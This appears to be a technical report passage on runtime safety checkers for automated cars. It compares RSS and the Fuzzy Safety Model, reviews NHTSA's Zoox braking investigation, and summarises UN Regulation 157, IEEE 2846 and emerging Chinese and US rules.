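The harm from a false intervention depends on how hard and how long the ego vehicle brakes. Suppose it is travelling at 20 metres per second, and another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared until it stops, and the driver then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a speed difference of 12 metres per second (43 km/h). If the ego vehicle brakes at 3 metres per second squared for only one second, the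 gap shrinks by just 3 metres before the driver reacts.

### Injuries after unnecessary braking

Unnecessary braking has injured people on public roads. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into two crashes in which motorcyclists ran into the back of Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's driving system. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), both cars were driving themselves in daylight, in conditions Zoox had designed the system to handle, and both crashes caused minor injuries.

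Zoox described the crashes in a chronology it filed with NHTSA. In Las Vegas, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind and crossed from the left to the right of the lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. RSS would not have required the car to brake for someone approaching from behind.

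NHTSA closed the investigation in March 2025, after examining data from Zoox on other cases of hard braking. Its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles, all of which it had already updated by November 2024. The company's preliminary view was that the problems were not a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was minor. It reported no cases of either problem after April 2024.

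NHTSA attributes the braking to Zoox's driving software as a whole, so the crashes can't be blamed on its separate collision check. But a false intervention by any component can cause the same kind of crash. Under RSS, a motorcyclist who follows too closely may be responsible, but NHTSA still treated unnecessary braking as a safety problem.

To find out whether the premise holds, a company would have to count, within the same fleet, both the crashes its checker prevented and those it caused. The record of automatic emergency braking, described earlier, suggests that the premise can hold for systems that intervene rarely and late. A checker that enforces full safe distances acts much earlier, so it has more chances both to prevent crashes and to brake needlessly.

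### Taking the numbers from recorded traffic

Developers can estimate the numbers from recorded traffic instead of choosing them by judgement. *SafeCast* (2025), which presents a system for predicting road users' movements, estimates their limits on acceleration, braking and sideways movement from their past trajectories. The limits can then vary with the weather, road type and driving style. Other researchers have fitted RSS parameters to 200 cut-ins recorded in Shanghai.

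Ordinary traffic contains few emergency stops, so a limit fitted to recordings of it may not cover how hard the leader could brake in an emergency, which the rule is supposed to do. For example, if nobody in a recording brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, fitting the leader's limit to that recording gives the 23-metre distance from the table above.

Recorded traffic can show how a rule compares with human habits. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined 14.3 million data points from Waymo's public driving data and found that just over half of drivers strictly kept the safe distance. On a scale where 1 means full compliance, the overall score was 0.867 and very few drivers scored below 0.4, so most violations were moderate. Breaking the rule is normal, as Althoff and Lösch also found in American traffic. Drivers who break it usually avoid a crash because the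 car ahead rarely brakes as hard as it can.

A planner that has learned from human driving will probably pick up the habit of following too closely, and a strict checker would then intervene constantly. Quick reactions help, because at most 4.1% of the following distances that Althoff and Lösch measured would be too short for a car that responded within 0.4 seconds.

But this result also depends on both vehicles braking equally hard. If they do, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that responds in 0.3 seconds needs a gap of only 9 metres. With the RSS values used above, in which the ego vehicle brakes half as hard as the leader, the same response time requires a gap of 70 metres. An automated car can follow as closely as people do only if its developers trust it to brake as hard as the car ahead.

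### Models of a careful driver

Regulators face the same choice of numbers when they decide which crashes an automated car must avoid. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers systems that drive within a motorway lane while a person remains available to take over. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h. Its benchmarks are models of how a car or driver responds to danger. If the model avoids a crash in simulation, the automated car must avoid it too.

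The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, compared four such models. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) focuses on cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the ego vehicle's lane.

The simplest model is a formula in the regulation. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

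v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v_rel is the speed difference in metres per second. While the ego vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared to match the other car's speed, the gap shrinks by v_rel²/(2 × 6) metres. Dividing that distance by v_rel gives the first part of the formula, a time to collision. The 0.35 seconds is the delay before full braking. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 10 km/h, the limit is 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 metres. The formula applies once the other car has started to enter the lane, provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

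The regulation also contains a model of a "competent and careful" human driver. This driver notices a cut-in when the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 1.15 seconds to recognise the risk and reach the brake, then brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared, but only if the time to collision is below two seconds.

The third model is a driver who obeys RSS. The fourth is the team's own Fuzzy Safety Model, which later became part of the regulation.

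### The Fuzzy Safety Model

RSS classifies a distance as either safe or dangerous. The Fuzzy Safety Model instead calculates a degree of danger between 0 and 1, and the harder a situation looks, the harder the car brakes. It works in three steps:

1. It checks whether the other car is ahead, is moving towards the ego vehicle's lane and would arrive there before the ego vehicle has passed.
2. If so, it calculates two scores. The proactive score shows whether the ego vehicle could stop in time if the other car braked hard. It is 0 if comfortable braking would be enough and 1 if the car would need at least its full braking. The critical score shows whether a collision is close even if the other car keeps its speed.
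3. If only the proactive score is above 0, the car brakes at that fraction of its comfortable limit. If the critical score is also above 0, the braking rises from the comfortable limit towards the maximum.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second has just moved in front of the ego vehicle, which is travelling at 25. The table uses the values that Mattas and colleagues chose, including a comfortable limit of 3 metres per second squared and a maximum of 6. It shows the braking that each model requests before the ego vehicle has begun to slow down:

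| Gap | Fuzzy Safety Model | RSS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | None | None |
| 70 m | 1.6 m/s² | None |
| 50 m | 2.7 m/s² | None |
| 40 m | 3.0 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| 7 m | 4.3 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| 5 m | 6.0 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

With these values, the RSS distance is 48 metres. A car that obeys RSS does nothing at 49 metres and brakes hard at 47, so a small measurement error can trigger a large reaction. With the Fuzzy Safety Model, a 2-metre error changes the braking only slightly at most distances, but the car starts to slow down much earlier.

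### Crashes and needless braking in the comparison

Mattas and colleagues tested the models on drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They selected the 99 most severe cut-ins, where the human driver had always avoided a crash, and simulated each one with the models in place of the driver. To measure needless braking, they used 243,897 pairs of vehicles that had stayed in neighbouring lanes, where no reaction was necessary.

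| Model | Crashes in 99 cut-ins | Pairs with needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 formula | 14 | 0 |
| Competent and careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

The two older models crashed because they did not brake until the situation was an emergency. In the cut-ins where they crashed, the human drivers had seen the danger coming and slowed down early, so none braked harder than 3 metres per second squared. A regulator that used these models as its only benchmark would accept crashes that ordinary drivers avoid with mild braking.

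RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model both avoided every crash. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked needlessly for 6.5% of pairs, about 20 times as often as RSS, but usually gently. RSS braked hard whenever it braked, and in one case it slowed the car by 25 metres per second. RSS's 786 hard stops could well be worse for the traffic behind than the Fuzzy Safety Model's thousands of slight slowdowns, but the study did not simulate the following vehicles.

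In other simulations, RSS braking caused some crashes. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and a car 20 metres ahead in the next lane is doing 10 km/h. The slower car is 1.6 metres to the side and drifts across at 0.6 metres per second, so it reaches the ego vehicle's path after 2.7 seconds. If both cars are 5 metres long and the ego vehicle holds its speed, it is fully past after 2.2 seconds. If it instead starts braking after 0.75 seconds, at 6 metres per second squared, it is still alongside when the slower car arrives. The first step of the Fuzzy Safety Model prevents this braking.

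The comparison does not prove that the Fuzzy Safety Model is best. The model's developers ran the test and chose the values for RSS, and different values would have changed the counts. The recordings also contained no crashes, so they could show that a model was worse than the drivers, but not how it would perform in situations where people crash.

### A test on real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) used more dangerous situations in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes involving cut-ins from an American study that had equipped volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. They then replaced each driver's braking with the response of either the competent and careful driver model or the Fuzzy Safety Model. Without any response, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash.

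The competent and careful driver model crashed in three of the cases. In the 34 cases where it braked, it typically braked half a second later than the real driver. All three crashes involved a car moving sideways quickly. The model responds to the car's position in the lane after a fixed delay, so it cannot react faster when the situation is more urgent.

The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash but typically braked 0.7 seconds before the real driver did. In five cases it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement. They add that a benchmark can also be too cautious. If the model brakes at a slight drift that even a careful person would ignore, it may avoid a later crash that no person could have prevented. A regulator would then hold the automated car to a higher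 standard than intended.

The volunteers were younger than the average driver and probably not especially careful, so a model of a careful driver should have done at least as well. The sample is small, and it excludes cases in which the driver steered away, because neither model can steer.

### Allowing a brief breach of the safe distance

No automated car can keep the full safe distance all the time, because other drivers move into it. In the traffic that Althoff and Lösch studied, 24% of merges on the boulevard and 29% on the highway were into gaps already too short for a driver who needs two seconds to respond. A practical rule therefore has to specify how quickly the car must restore its distance.

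RSS requires firm braking until the distance is safe again. In *A verification framework for behavioral safety of self-driving cars*, Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2022) propose a more lenient rule with two distances. The ego vehicle may temporarily be closer than the strict safe distance if it stays beyond a shorter minimum and acts to restore the full distance. The software keeps tracking the situation and classifies the behaviour as unsafe only if the vehicle fails to meet these conditions.

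The RSS formula can illustrate the idea, although Wu and colleagues use their own distance formulas. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the strict distance is 79 metres, and another car merges 40 metres ahead at the same speed. Strict RSS requires the ego vehicle to brake at 4 metres per second squared. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs only 19 metres to avoid a collision, so it could slow down more gently, at 1 metre per second squared. After four seconds, the gap has grown to 48 metres, and the strict distance has also fallen to 48 metres because the ego vehicle is slower.

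This reduces the risk from behind, but for those four seconds the ego vehicle depends on being able to brake fully. If a wet road limits its braking to 4 metres per second squared, it could hit the car ahead in an emergency. A lenient rule also has to limit how long and how often the car may use the exception. Otherwise, a planner could follow at the shorter distance for most of a journey, and the strict distance would have no effect.

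The sixth premise is therefore more plausible for a checker that brakes in proportion to the danger than for one that makes a hard stop at every breach. But proportional braking is harder to prove safe and requires developers to choose more numbers.

### What IEEE 2846 leaves open

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, has tried to make these choices explicit. Its standard 2846 lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model such as RSS. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), these assumptions cover how vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users might reasonably be expected to move in common driving situations.

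The standard specifies which assumptions developers must make but leaves the values to them. For example, a developer might have to assume a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, but could set it at 6 or 8 metres per second squared. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes methods for identifying values, updating them as a situation develops and validating them against the safety model's output. IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* states that following this practice does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

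This flexibility makes sense because a suitable value for Munich in summer may be wrong for a mountain road in winter. But two companies' cars can both follow the standard and keep very different distances, so they are comparable only if the companies publish their values.

### What regulators ask for

Regulation 157 sets some numbers itself, including the 6 metres per second squared and 0.35 seconds in its formula. These numbers define which crashes the car must avoid, and the manufacturer decides how to avoid them. Mattas and colleagues explain that regulators prefer such requirements because they are easy to test, but that poorly chosen ones may do little to improve safety. Rules that specify how the car must drive are riskier because they can force manufacturers to use inferior designs. The regulation also contains a few of these rules, such as a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead.

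The newer UN rules rely less on fixed numbers. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold.

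GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the other main requirements. Manufacturers must have a system for managing safety within the company, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor their vehicles after release. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on this evidence than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. This approach can accommodate new designs, but the result depends on how critically the authorities examine a manufacturer's argument.

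China has approved its first mandatory safety standard for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that these cars must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. If a driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must manoeuvre itself into the safest possible state. Testing whether a car is as safe as an attentive driver requires a model of that driver, and the European comparisons show how much the result can depend on the model.

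The United States is still developing its first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up this work, according to an opinion article in Streetsblog, a transport news site. The article urges the agency to test how cars behave when normal rules no longer apply, such as when a police officer directs traffic against the signals. It argues that regulators need evidence of a safe default action, but not access to every line of software.

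None of these published accounts of the UN, Chinese and American plans mentions a requirement for a runtime checker. Regulation 157 leaves the design of the driving software to the manufacturer, and IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions behind a safety model. China's rule on unanswered takeover requests calls for a fallback, not a component that tests every trajectory. A manufacturer can include a checker in its safety case, but would presumably also have to justify the numbers in the checker's rules.
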